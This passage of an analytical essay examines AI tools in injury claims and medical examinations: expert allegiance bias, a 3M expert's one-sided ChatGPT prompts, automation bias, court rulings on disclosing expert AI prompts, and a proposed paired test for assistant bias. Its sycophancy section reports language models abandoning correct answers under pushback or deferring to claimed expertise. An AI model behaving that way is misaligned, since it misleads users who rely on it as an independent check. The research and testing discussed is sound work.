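Suppose the firm takes a third of any settlement. The manufacturer of the pallet jack offers $60,000, and another 60 hours of work would probably raise that to $75,000. Pruitt would gain $10,000 and the firm only $5,000, and the firm could easily earn more by spending those hours on new clients. Software the firm has tuned to close cases quickly could recommend accepting the offer. Lawyers faced this temptation long before AI, and their professional duties forbid them to give in to it. A software recommendation may make the temptation harder for the lawyer to notice and for the client to question.

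### The vendors' case

Vendors can fairly reply that critics understate the problems with human adjusters. Two adjusters may value the same back injury very differently depending on their experience and how tired they are, while software gives the same answer to the same facts. This consistency helps claimants who would have drawn the harsher adjuster, and it makes a slant easier to find because an auditor can rerun thousands of files. Speed also matters to Pruitt, because a benefit is worth more to her in March than in July. However, the Allstate settlement limits the argument from consistency, because Allstate used the same program everywhere but tuned it unevenly between regions.

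Buyers also need accurate tools for some purposes. An insurer has to set money aside for each claim, and it will run short if its software's estimates are always too low. The vendor therefore can't build in a bias for every use. But an insurer with an accurate forecast of $50,000 can still have the software recommend an opening offer of $30,000, so an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a fair offer.

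Many summary tools link each statement to the page it came from, so an examiner can check it in seconds. These links protect against invented facts, but they do less to reveal facts that the template left out, because an omitted fact has no link.

Vendors have a commercial reason to care about omissions too. If Pruitt's lawyer shows at the hearing that a summary missed the treating doctor's main finding, the examiner looks careless and the IME company may switch vendors. A vendor that also sells to claimants' lawyers risks losing those customers. This is probably the best argument in the vendors' favour, and is stronger for IME reports, which lawyers read closely, than for a score that never leaves the insurer's system.

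Having customers on both sides doesn't prove that a product is neutral, because each side may use different settings. But it does let the vendor test for differences by running Pruitt's records once with the insurer's template and once with her lawyer's. The vendor could then show both sides every fact that appears in only one of the summaries.

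## Whether the assistant leans toward the side that instructs it

A vendor could test a program for bias by running Pruitt's records through it once for each side. Psychologists have measured bias in human experts in a similar way, and their results provide a baseline. A program that leans toward the insurer might still be an improvement if it leans less than the doctors who use it.

### How far human experts lean

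When experts for opposing sides assess the same person, their conclusions tend to favor the side that hired them. Researchers found this pattern in real cases involving sexual offenders, even when both experts used the same scoring instrument. But real cases can't show that being hired influenced the experts' judgment, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls this choice of experts a "selection effect".

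In the 2013 study *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to sides themselves instead of letting lawyers choose them. They attracted experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists with free training, then paid 108 of them to review offenders' files. Some believed they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all scored the same four files, as Big Think explained.

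The experts scored offenders on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse, and the Static-99R, which is based mostly on facts such as age and earlier convictions. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher risk scores on average. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average expert on the prosecution side would score an offender higher than about 80 percent of the experts on the defence side. The gaps were larger on the checklist, which leaves more to judgment.

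In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie said the team was "surprised by how easy it was" to find the effect and noted that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively.

None of the files concerned an injury. If the difference between the instruments carries over to injuries, Pruitt's examiner would probably favor the hiring side least on findings such as how far she can bend and most on whether the accident caused the herniation, which is almost entirely a matter of judgment. The effect could be larger in an IME, because an IME doctor may earn much of a year's income from a few insurers, while Murrie's experts had only a brief relationship with their supposed client. It could also be smaller, because the prospect of being questioned under oath may keep some IME doctors careful, and no lawyer ever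 questioned Murrie's experts that way about their scores.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how retained experts can come to feel part of a team, and how something like tunnel vision can lead them to emphasise evidence for their side and disregard the rest. Selection adds to this drift. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, a 2016 survey of 206 forensic psychologists, found that those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

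Another study is closer to an injury claim, though it didn't assign anyone a side. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* gave experts the case of a person who might have been faking symptoms, then results from tests that detect exaggeration. Normal results should have lowered the experts' suspicion, but it stayed near the middle of the scale, at 50, in each round. Forensic experts were more suspicious than clinicians, at 58 against 51. An accurate AI summary of the evidence in Pruitt's favour might therefore change an examiner's mind less than its designers hope.

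### The expert who asked for "0% at fault"

In an unusually well-documented case from industrial litigation, an expert steered an AI model toward a client's side. The expert worked for an engineering firm and was not a medical expert.

In January 2020, leaking gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston when a worker switched on a light. The explosion killed three people and damaged or destroyed hundreds of homes, according to ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026). Survivors sued 3M, which was responsible for inspecting the factory's gas detection system. 3M blamed Watson Grinding and hired Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering to write an independent report. He charged $475 an hour and received $90,000, or pay for about 190 hours, for 30 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write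 Report* (2026).

During discovery, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours so that he could produce his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that he had asked for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" That question may be more damaging than the request for a defence, since it suggests that he needed ChatGPT's help with the equipment the case was about.

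Koebler writes that ChatGPT produced significant portions of the report. The plaintiffs put its share at more than 80 percent, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. 3M tried to disqualify its own paid expert, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand to explain his use of AI, and he told the jury about the prompts.

On August 10, 2026, the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs and found 3M 30 percent responsible, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm Arnold & Itkin. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

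The prompts may not explain the verdict, because other juries have disagreed about the same explosion without them. In November 2025 one jury put 49 percent of the responsibility on 3M, as The Texas Lawbook reported. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that in May 2026 another jury blamed Watson Grinding alone. The August figure falls between the two.

Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for a defence of 3M and got one, as he would have from a lawyer, so the logs don't show that ChatGPT leans toward whoever uses it. The problem is that the result went into a report that was supposed to be independent. An examiner who typed "show that Pruitt has 0 percent impairment" would be doing the same thing. The instruction might even come from someone else, since some experts in Bond Solon's survey would accept a solicitor's AI-generated draft. It is harder to say what an assistant does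 when an examiner asks for a fair summary and merely mentions working for the insurer.

### How readily language models agree with their users

A language model can learn to flatter people or agree with them too much, even though it has no fee to protect or colleagues to please. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It can arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

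A common test for this leaning is to object to a correct answer and see whether the model backs down. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough objections could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since.

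The problem persists, however. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London reported that all 15 models in their study gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when researchers pushed back, mostly at the first objection. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that the report gives no results for individual models. Readers therefore can't tell whether the newest ones did better.

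Illingworth then had 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three false climate claims, using three kinds of pressure: disagreement, a claim to be an expert, and made-up evidence. Only ChatGPT stopped correcting Illingworth, and it did so after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Illingworth tried each combination of tool, claim and pressure only once, so a second round could easily give different results.

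The claim of expertise matters in independent medical examinations because the person using the assistant really is a doctor. An assistant should probably defer to a spinal surgeon on matters such as how a disc looks on a scan. But if the surgeon has overlooked a note that contradicts the theory that the herniation is old, an assistant that defers is no use as a check.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write messages telling people that either a brand-name drug or its generic equivalent was unsafe and that they should take the other instead. The models could match the two names to the same drug, yet some of them wrote the misleading message every time. They refused far more often when the prompt allowed them to refuse and instructed them to recall the facts first. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence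 about current ones. The effect of adding one or two sentences is still relevant to anyone who writes the background instructions for an examiner's software.

None of these experiments used a disability claim or a forensic file. When a user says the Earth is flat, testers can tell if a model gives in, because the claim is false. But Pruitt's impairment could reasonably be 6 percent or 9 percent, so a model could switch from one figure to the other to suit the user without writing anything false. A test that counts false answers would not detect this. The model also has less reason to resist, because neither figure is clearly wrong.

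### Whether the examiner would notice

An examiner can detect a slanted summary only by comparing it with the records. Several court cases suggest that experts and their lawyers miss even errors that are much easier to find.

In a 2025 copyright case against Anthropic, the defence used a language model to format an expert's citations, and a manual check missed an error the model introduced. According to *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the judge struck out the paragraph containing the error and said the mistake undermined the credibility of the expert's whole declaration. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a more lenient ruling on a Dr Sawyer, who cited sources that an AI tool had made up. The court admitted his opinions because his method was otherwise reliable, and left the defence to question him about the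 citations.

Injured people can suffer from such errors too. In August 2026 a federal judge ended an Army nurse's lawsuit against a supplement maker. The judge concluded that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations from a bot, according to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*.

We only hear about errors that somebody caught, so these cases don't show how often experts miss one. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, give a better idea. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about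 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

Those radiologists had the scan in front of them. An examiner who works from a summary of 600 pages has to look for the evidence, which takes more effort and is easier to skip. The examiner may also have more time and more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment, so the rates won't transfer exactly.

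In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked notes that a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations. About 1.5 percent of the sentences in the notes were invented, and about 3.5 percent of the sentences in the transcripts contained something relevant that the notes left out. The clinicians classed 44 percent of the inventions but only 17 percent of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

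Current models may well make fewer errors, though a claim file from a dozen clinics is harder to summarise than one conversation. The bigger problem with applying these figures to claims is that the clinicians judged what mattered for treatment. Pruitt's years without back trouble hardly matter to a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a herniated disc now, but they matter a great deal to a judge deciding whether the accident caused it. Leaving them out of a summary could decide her case, even if a clinician would call the omission minor.

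Allegiance and automation bias can also reinforce each other. An examiner who already expects the herniation to be old has little reason to question a summary that opens with old back pain. If the summary opened with the years without treatment, the same examiner would probably check it much more carefully, and so be more likely to catch errors favouring Pruitt than errors favouring the insurer.

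### A paired test

Murrie's design would work for software too, and nobody would have to deceive 108 psychologists. A test of an examiner's assistant could run as follows:

1. Doctors who work for both sides build a back-injury file like Pruitt's. They agree in advance on 20 facts that a fair summary should include, ten that help the insurer and ten that help her.
2. The testers write three instructions that differ in only one sentence. In one, the insurer has retained the examiner. In another, Pruitt's lawyer has. In the third, the court has appointed the examiner and neither side is the client.
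3. They run each instruction 100 times and start a new session each time, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. People who don't know which instruction produced which output record the impairment rating and check which of the 20 facts appear.

The allegiance effect is then the gap between the two sides' average ratings, measured in standard deviations:

allegiance effect = (average rating for Pruitt's side − average rating for the insurer's side) ÷ pooled standard deviation

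The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the two sets of ratings. When both sets have the same number of runs, it is the square root of the average of their variances. Suppose the insurer's runs average 6 percent impairment, those for Pruitt's lawyer average 9 percent, and the pooled standard deviation is 4 points. The effect is (9 − 6) ÷ 4 = 0.75. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random run for Pruitt's lawyer would give a higher rating than a random run for the insurer about 70 percent of the time.

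The test needs many runs because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check calculations. The judge tried a similar calculation in Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. With only ten runs per side, a measured effect of 0.75 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.7, so the testers couldn't rule out that the assistant had no lean. With 100 runs per side, the interval narrows to roughly 0.5 to 1.0. The testers should also use many different files, since an assistant might lean in cases about back injuries but not in cases about burns.

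The runs for the court show which instruction moved the rating more. If they average 8.5 percent, most of the gap comes from the insurer's instruction, and if they average 6.5 percent, most of it comes from the lawyer's.

A vendor could fairly object that the effect size makes a more consistent program look more biased. If the ratings varied by only 1 point instead of 4, the same 3-point gap would produce an effect of 3. Nobody should compare the result directly with Murrie's 0.85 either, because the spread in that experiment came from differences among people, while here it comes from one program answering the same prompt repeatedly. The testers should also report the gap in percentage points, since Pruitt's award depends on those points.

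They could then make the instructions more partisan in steps, first naming the client, then asking for help with the client's case, and finally using a prompt as blunt as Autenrieth's. An assistant working for a lawyer may have good reason to comply with all of them, but one drafting an independent report shouldn't change its conclusions when it learns the client's name, and should object to the bluntest prompt. In another version, the examiner would answer the first draft with "this looks degenerative to me", because the UNESCO results suggest that a model that starts out fair may not stay fair after an objection.

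### What the ratings would miss

An assistant could give the same rating to everyone and still be partisan in what it left out. These are invented results for one that does:

| Who has retained the examiner | Average impairment rating | Insurer's ten facts included | Pruitt's ten facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | 7% | 9 | 5 |
| Nobody (court appointment) | 7% | 9 | 9 |
| Pruitt's lawyer | 7% | 6 | 9 |

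The allegiance effect here is zero, but an adjuster who read the insurer's version would miss half of what supports Pruitt's claim and might reasonably stop her payments. The test therefore has to count facts as well as ratings. Even that count would not measure order or emphasis, since a summary that first mentions the years without treatment on page nine still includes them.

Some of the slant may come from how documents are selected, before the assistant summarises them. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose the documents she would review. If a search prompt for Pruitt's file asked for "evidence of earlier back problems", the assistant could summarise the resulting 40 pages fairly and the examiner would still get a one-sided account. A test that starts from a fixed file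 would not detect this slant.

A program could also be wrong by the same amount for everyone. If it learned to rate backs from reports that insurers had commissioned, it might give Pruitt 4 percent whoever asked, when most doctors would give her 8. The runs for the court wouldn't reveal this, because a neutral instruction doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. The testers would need ratings from a panel of doctors for comparison. (A program that rates some groups of claimants lower than others is a separate problem.)

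Users can also get a partisan result from an unbiased assistant by running it more than once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) notes that a biased expert may be an outlier whose fringe views suit the litigant, rather than a hired gun or an unconscious team player. With software, finding an outlier takes minutes. Suppose an assistant's ratings average 7.5 percent whoever asks, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the insurer's doctor runs it three times and keeps the lowest rating, that rating will average about 4.1 percent. If Pruitt's doctor keeps the highest of three, it will average about 10.9 percent. The gap of 6.8 points is more than twice the one in the earlier example, even though the assistant favors neither side. The discarded runs would reveal the selection, but only if someone kept them.

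An insurer acts on the doctor's opinion, not directly on the program's output. A follow-up experiment could give doctors all 600 pages along with a summary written for the insurer, for Pruitt's lawyer or for the court, and ask each doctor for a rating and a list of anything the summary had missed. If the ratings still followed the summaries, the doctors would have failed to correct the slant. Another group should work without AI, half believing that the insurer had hired them and half that Pruitt's lawyer had. Comparing the groups would show whether the assistant adds to the lean that doctors already have or reduces it.

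## Whether the other side can see how AI was used

If the report on Joanne Pruitt is slanted, some of the best evidence may be the instructions her examiner typed and the outputs the examiner threw away. Her lawyer can use them only if they still exist and a judge orders the examiner to hand them over. American judges have ruled on such requests since 2024, and their decisions have depended mainly on who wrote the prompt and why. Charlotin, who keeps a database of rulings on AI prompts, had listed only eight by May 2026, most of them from American trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges.

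### Prompts that lawyers write

Lawyers get the most protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case, OpenAI wanted to see the tests that the plaintiffs' lawyers had run on ChatGPT before suing. The court held that the prompts contained the lawyers' mental impressions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026). That made them opinion work product, which an opponent can almost never get. An opponent can get ordinary work product, such as a table of treatment dates, by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), another judge protected both the prompts that music publishers' lawyers had used to investigate Claude and Claude's answers.

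So if Pruitt's lawyer asks an assistant for the hardest questions the insurer could put to her, the insurer will probably never see the exchange. The insurer's lawyer gets the same protection for a prompt about how to attack Pruitt's treating doctor.

### Prompts that parties write

People who use a chatbot without a lawyer's involvement have had mixed results. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant used Claude to create 31 documents about his case. He meant to share them with his lawyers, who hadn't asked for them. Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the privacy policy let Anthropic collect what he typed and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. The documents weren't work product either, because he hadn't prepared them at his lawyers' direction and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

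A week earlier, a judge in Michigan had reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The defendants argued that she had given up any protection by sharing her material with it. The judge disagreed, reasoning that a party loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to get it to one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

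In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case from March 2026, the judge accepted that work-product protection can cover an unrepresented person's use of AI. But the judge still made Archie Morgan name the program he had used with the other side's confidential documents, because Morgan hadn't shown that the name would reveal anything about his strategy. A New Mexico court adopted the same reasoning on work product in April, in *Tym v. Cerno*.

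Arnold & Porter argues that *Heppner* and *Warner* are consistent. That is mostly right about confidentiality, because sharing something with an outsider generally destroys attorney-client privilege but not work-product protection. The decisions are harder to reconcile on who can create work product. The federal civil rule covers material a party prepares for litigation, whether or not a lawyer asked for it, but in *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff looked for a lawyer's direction or strategy. *Heppner* was a criminal case, which may explain part of the difference.

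The difference matters to Pruitt, who has a lawyer. Suppose she asks a chatbot on the night before her IME whether she has to mention the old physiotherapy. *Warner* suggests her question is protected. Under the reasoning in *Heppner*, the other side could get it and read it to a jury. She might be worse off than a claimant with no lawyer, because judges treat that claimant as both client and advocate. She would be safer if her lawyer told her what to ask and which program to use. She also can't get help from a chatbot while she testifies. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, the judge ordered a plaintiff to stop using ChatGPT after she admitted having it open during her deposition.

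### The historian and the fuel terminal

The leading case on testifying experts is *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* (also captioned *v. Equilon*), an environmental case with no medical evidence. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF) sued Shell and other companies in 2021, alleging that they had failed to prepare a fuel terminal on the harbour in New Haven, Connecticut, for storms and rising seas.

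CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about what Shell knew of these risks. Shell had handed over a very large number of documents. According to CLF, her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, ran them through OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on a private Microsoft server. The models returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on documents, and Oreskes then read the documents on those lists. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" and that it had generated nothing in her report.

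According to the law firm Alston & Bird, CLF gave Shell the search terms but declined to list every document it had made available to the AI. CLF also maintained that Oreskes had used only search terms, not "prompts". Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains why that distinction fails. A language model has no separate search mode, so any text it receives is a prompt. A term such as "sea level rise" has to come with instructions for what to look for and what to return. Kaurov had also worked interactively, so early results could shape later requests. Nobody can repeat what he did from the list of terms alone.

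On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected CLF's three arguments, in an order that eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* (2026) quotes at length:

- CLF argued that prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish held that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that the way Oreskes's team cut down the documents was part of hers.
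- CLF pointed to an agreement with Shell that protected experts' notes, drafts and communications. Farrish held that such an agreement must be "quite clear" before it blocks relevant evidence, and this one didn't clearly cover prompts.
- CLF said it had nothing left to produce. A judge usually accepts such a statement, but Kaurov's own declaration had referred to prompts. Farrish ordered CLF to search diligently and, if it found nothing, to say so in a signed response, with penalties available if that turned out to be untrue.

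CLF objected on June 1, the day its response was due, and District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order two days later. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) reports that CLF argued, among other objections, that Shell had only asked informally and had never served the formal requests that a court can enforce, and that the one precedent Farrish cited for his view of methodology wasn't about experts. Mayer Brown agreed that the precedent was thin. Shell replied that AI deserved no "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026). E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reported that Shell also argued it couldn't cross-examine Oreskes properly without the prompts.

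Oliver overruled every objection in November 2026 (Minerva26 gives conflicting dates within the month) and added a second reason. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to contain "the basis and reasons" for each opinion, and he held that prompts used to choose the documents an expert reviews are part of that basis.

The second reason goes further than the first because it would require the expert's side to disclose prompts with the report, as part of the basis for the opinion, even if nobody asks. The other side would have to know enough to ask for them if they were only part of a discoverable method. If a party leaves out something the rule requires, a court can bar it from using that material at trial, or even from calling the witness, unless the omission was justified or harmless.

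### The missing log

CLF has until December 18 to comply, but there may be little to hand over. In August 2025 it told Shell that it had stored no "experimental prompts". That December, Kaurov declared that he hadn't kept a complete log of prompts and outputs. By June 2026 CLF was saying that no log existed in any form.

Minerva26 thinks CLF must also ask Microsoft, whose service may keep prompts briefly to monitor abuse. If Microsoft has nothing either, Shell can argue that CLF should have preserved the prompts. When a party carelessly loses electronic evidence, federal judges can order measures to repair the harm. They reserve the worst penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable, for a party that meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Farrish did not find that CLF had hidden anything.

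The gap is also a problem for Oreskes, because even if her filter was fair, she can't show exactly what it was set to find.

### The same ruling in a back injury case

Suppose Pruitt's lawsuit over the pallet jack is in federal court and the manufacturer hires a doctor to examine her. The doctor's software picks 40 of her 600 pages, and the doctor reads only those. Under Oliver's reasoning, the instruction the software used to pick those pages is part of the basis for the doctor's opinion, and the manufacturer should disclose it with the report.

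The wording of the prompt could matter a great deal. An AI asked only for earlier back problems would probably skip a routine check-up at which Pruitt reported no pain two years before the accident. That page is among the best evidence that her back had recovered. Her lawyer has all 600 pages and could find the check-up without seeing the prompt, but the prompt would show why the doctor never read it. That is much more useful in cross-examination than the fact that the report doesn't mention it.

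Doctors who use AI to polish their writing have a better argument for keeping their prompts secret. The federal rules protect drafts of an expert's report in any form, and a request to shorten a paragraph looks more like drafting than like part of the expert's method. A request to "make the causation section more persuasive" is harder to classify. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) stresses that Farrish's order was narrow, covering one team's prompts in one case without deciding how to treat lawyers' prompts or every other use of AI.

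The rule also treats the two sides' doctors differently. An expert whom a party hires to testify must normally write a full report that explains the basis for the expert's opinions. A treating doctor usually doesn't have to, so Pruitt's lawyer can often give a shorter summary of what that doctor will say. The manufacturer could still ask the treating doctor in a deposition whether AI wrote the visit notes, but it might not learn about the software until then.

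### When the expert can't account for the output

Access to prompts matters less when the AI's mistake is visible in the report. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, the state's attorney general relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft it. According to *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025), the declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for another. The attorney general's office asked to file a corrected version. In January 2025 the judge refused and excluded the declaration, though she accepted that the office hadn't known about the errors.

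She also warned lawyers that they may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they checked the results (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"*, 2025). For an IME, the insurer's lawyer would ask the doctor before the report goes out. If the answer revealed a problem, the lawyer would either correct it or knowingly rely on a flawed report.

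In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust case, an expert checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge rejected his damages figures, which had other faults too. The judge also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability if necessary. An examiner who took a figure of 6 percent impairment from a program and kept no record of the exchange may have a good independent reason for the figure, but would have to prove it without one.

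Both cases involved a human witness whom a lawyer could question. A party might instead offer a program's output by itself, such as a printout estimating that Pruitt should have recovered within 12 weeks. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would have to meet Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability tests. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It isn't in force, and under the normal timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

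Rule 707 would have little effect on the usual IME, because a doctor signs the report and can testify. It might encourage insurers to have a doctor present the forecast. Rule 702 would then apply anyway, but some judges may find a number more convincing when a doctor endorses it.

### An insurer's own files and algorithms

An insurer's AI material is protected as work product only if the insurer made it because of a lawsuit it expected. Insurers investigate claims every day, so a summary an adjuster uses to decide whether to pay is normally an ordinary business record. In *Harper v. Auto-Owners* (1991), an Indiana federal court presumed that whatever an insurer prepares before its final decision on a policyholder's claim is not work product, though the insurer can rebut that presumption. Other courts use a different cutoff, and some state courts protect claim files much more broadly.

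To see how this would work, suppose Pruitt had bought her disability policy herself, so that she could sue the insurer in federal court under the usual discovery rules. A judge who followed *Harper* would probably treat the insurer's AI records like this:

| AI record | When and why the insurer made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of her medical records | Before the decision, to help the adjuster | Pruitt gets it |
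| Forecast that she would recover in 12 weeks | Before the decision, to choose which claims to review | Pruitt gets the forecast; the insurer may resist revealing how the model works |
| Estimate of her chances at trial | After she sued, for the insurer's lawyer | Protected |
| New summary of the same records | After she sued, with the lawyer's theories in the prompt | Protected, though the insurer can't withhold the underlying records |

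Insurers often object that the details of an algorithm are trade secrets. In federal court that objection is rarely decisive, because a judge can order disclosure with conditions, such as letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see the material. The threshold that triggered the review, the summary template and the background instructions would be easier for Pruitt's lawyer to understand than the source code and more likely to show a slant, so the lawyer might not need the code.

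Disputes over such material can last for years, as Allstate's did. The company resisted handing over documents that McKinsey had prepared about its claims handling, arguing that they were trade secrets. In 2007 a Missouri judge fined it $25,000 a day for withholding them. Florida's insurance regulator then suspended its right to sell new policies in the state over a similar refusal, and in 2008 Allstate released about 150,000 pages. Pruitt can't suspend an insurer's licence as a regulator can. A judge must also weigh the burden of a request against what the case is worth, which favours large class actions over one person's claim for a bad back.

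Courts also resist "discovery on discovery", in which one side investigates how the other searched its own files, unless there is evidence that something specific is missing. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) draws this lesson from *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a June 2026 ruling on using generative AI to find documents for the other side. If an insurer used AI to collect its emails about Pruitt, her lawyer would need to point to a gap, such as an email reply that the insurer never produced. This is consistent with the ruling on Oreskes because her search shaped an opinion that a jury would hear, whereas an insurer's search for documents only determines what it hands over.

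### Boards and benefit appeals

Most of these rules don't apply to Pruitt's workers' compensation claim. Many boards allow much less discovery than a federal court, because they are supposed to decide claims quickly and cheaply. Her lawyer can question the examiner in a deposition, and that may be the only chance to learn that AI was involved.

In California, a party that wants to send information to a Qualified Medical Evaluator must serve it on the other side 20 days beforehand. An insurer that sent its AI summary to the evaluator would have to show it to the worker first. This wouldn't reveal the prompt or the adjuster's risk scores, but the worker could compare the summary with the records before the evaluator read it.

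If Pruitt's disability policy came through her job, she can get more documents during the insurer's internal appeal than in court. The court allows little discovery beyond the insurer's file, although many judges permit some into conflicts of interest. During the appeal, federal rules entitle her to free copies of all relevant documents, including anything "generated in the course of making the benefit determination", even if the insurer didn't rely on it. An AI summary of her records fits that description well, and a risk score that affected the decision probably does too. She has to ask for these documents, and few people would think to. Her lawyer should make the request during the appeal and name AI summaries, scores and prompts specifically, because it may be too late to add them once the case is in court.

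### Fear of exposure

Experts ought to be less likely to write the worst prompts if they know the other side may see them. Koebler reports that jurors in the 3M trial heard about the expert's prompts, which gives other experts a good reason not to type anything similar. Lawyers also have a reason to supervise their experts, since they would have to defend the prompts in front of the jury.

But an examiner can avoid exposure without becoming any fairer. The simplest way is to leave no record by using a personal phone or a service that stores nothing. The examiner can also let the insurer's lawyer write the one-sided prompt and send over only the 40 pages the AI finds. Pruitt's lawyer would learn which pages the doctor considered but might never see the prompt, because it is the work product of the insurer's lawyer. The law therefore gives its strongest protection to the insurer's lawyer, who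 has the most reason to slant the search. The doctor can prevent a slanted selection by asking for the complete file, and opposing lawyers should always ask whether the doctor did.

Disclosure can also discourage useful work. A careful examiner might ask for the best argument that Pruitt is exaggerating and then for the best argument that she isn't. The first prompt sounds hostile on its own. An examiner who fears that a lawyer will quote it out of context may ask for neither argument, which will make the report worse.

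So far, an expert's honesty seems to have had little to do with whether a log survives. The 3M expert's embarrassing prompts were still in his ChatGPT history. Oreskes's team used a private server, which was better for confidentiality, and kept no complete log. If there is no penalty for losing a log, experts with something to hide will lose theirs. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that a company that fails to preserve AI materials can lose its expert or face an adverse jury instruction. Oliver's ruling makes losing the expert more plausible, because a party can be barred from using evidence whose basis it didn't disclose, even if it didn't mean to hide anything. A judge would still have to decide how that applies to prompts that no longer exist.

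Federal prosecutors are starting to ask companies similar questions. In a memo dated December 3, 2026, the Justice Department told them to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the instructions people gave an AI system and what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo mentions "zero data retention", meaning the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memo creates no new legal duties and doesn't apply to expert witnesses, but an insurer that requires its examiners to use a zero-retention service should be ready to explain why.

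### What an examiner should keep

An examiner who uses AI for anything beyond dictation or spelling should save enough for another doctor to repeat the work:

- The name and version of the program, the date, and any settings the examiner changed.
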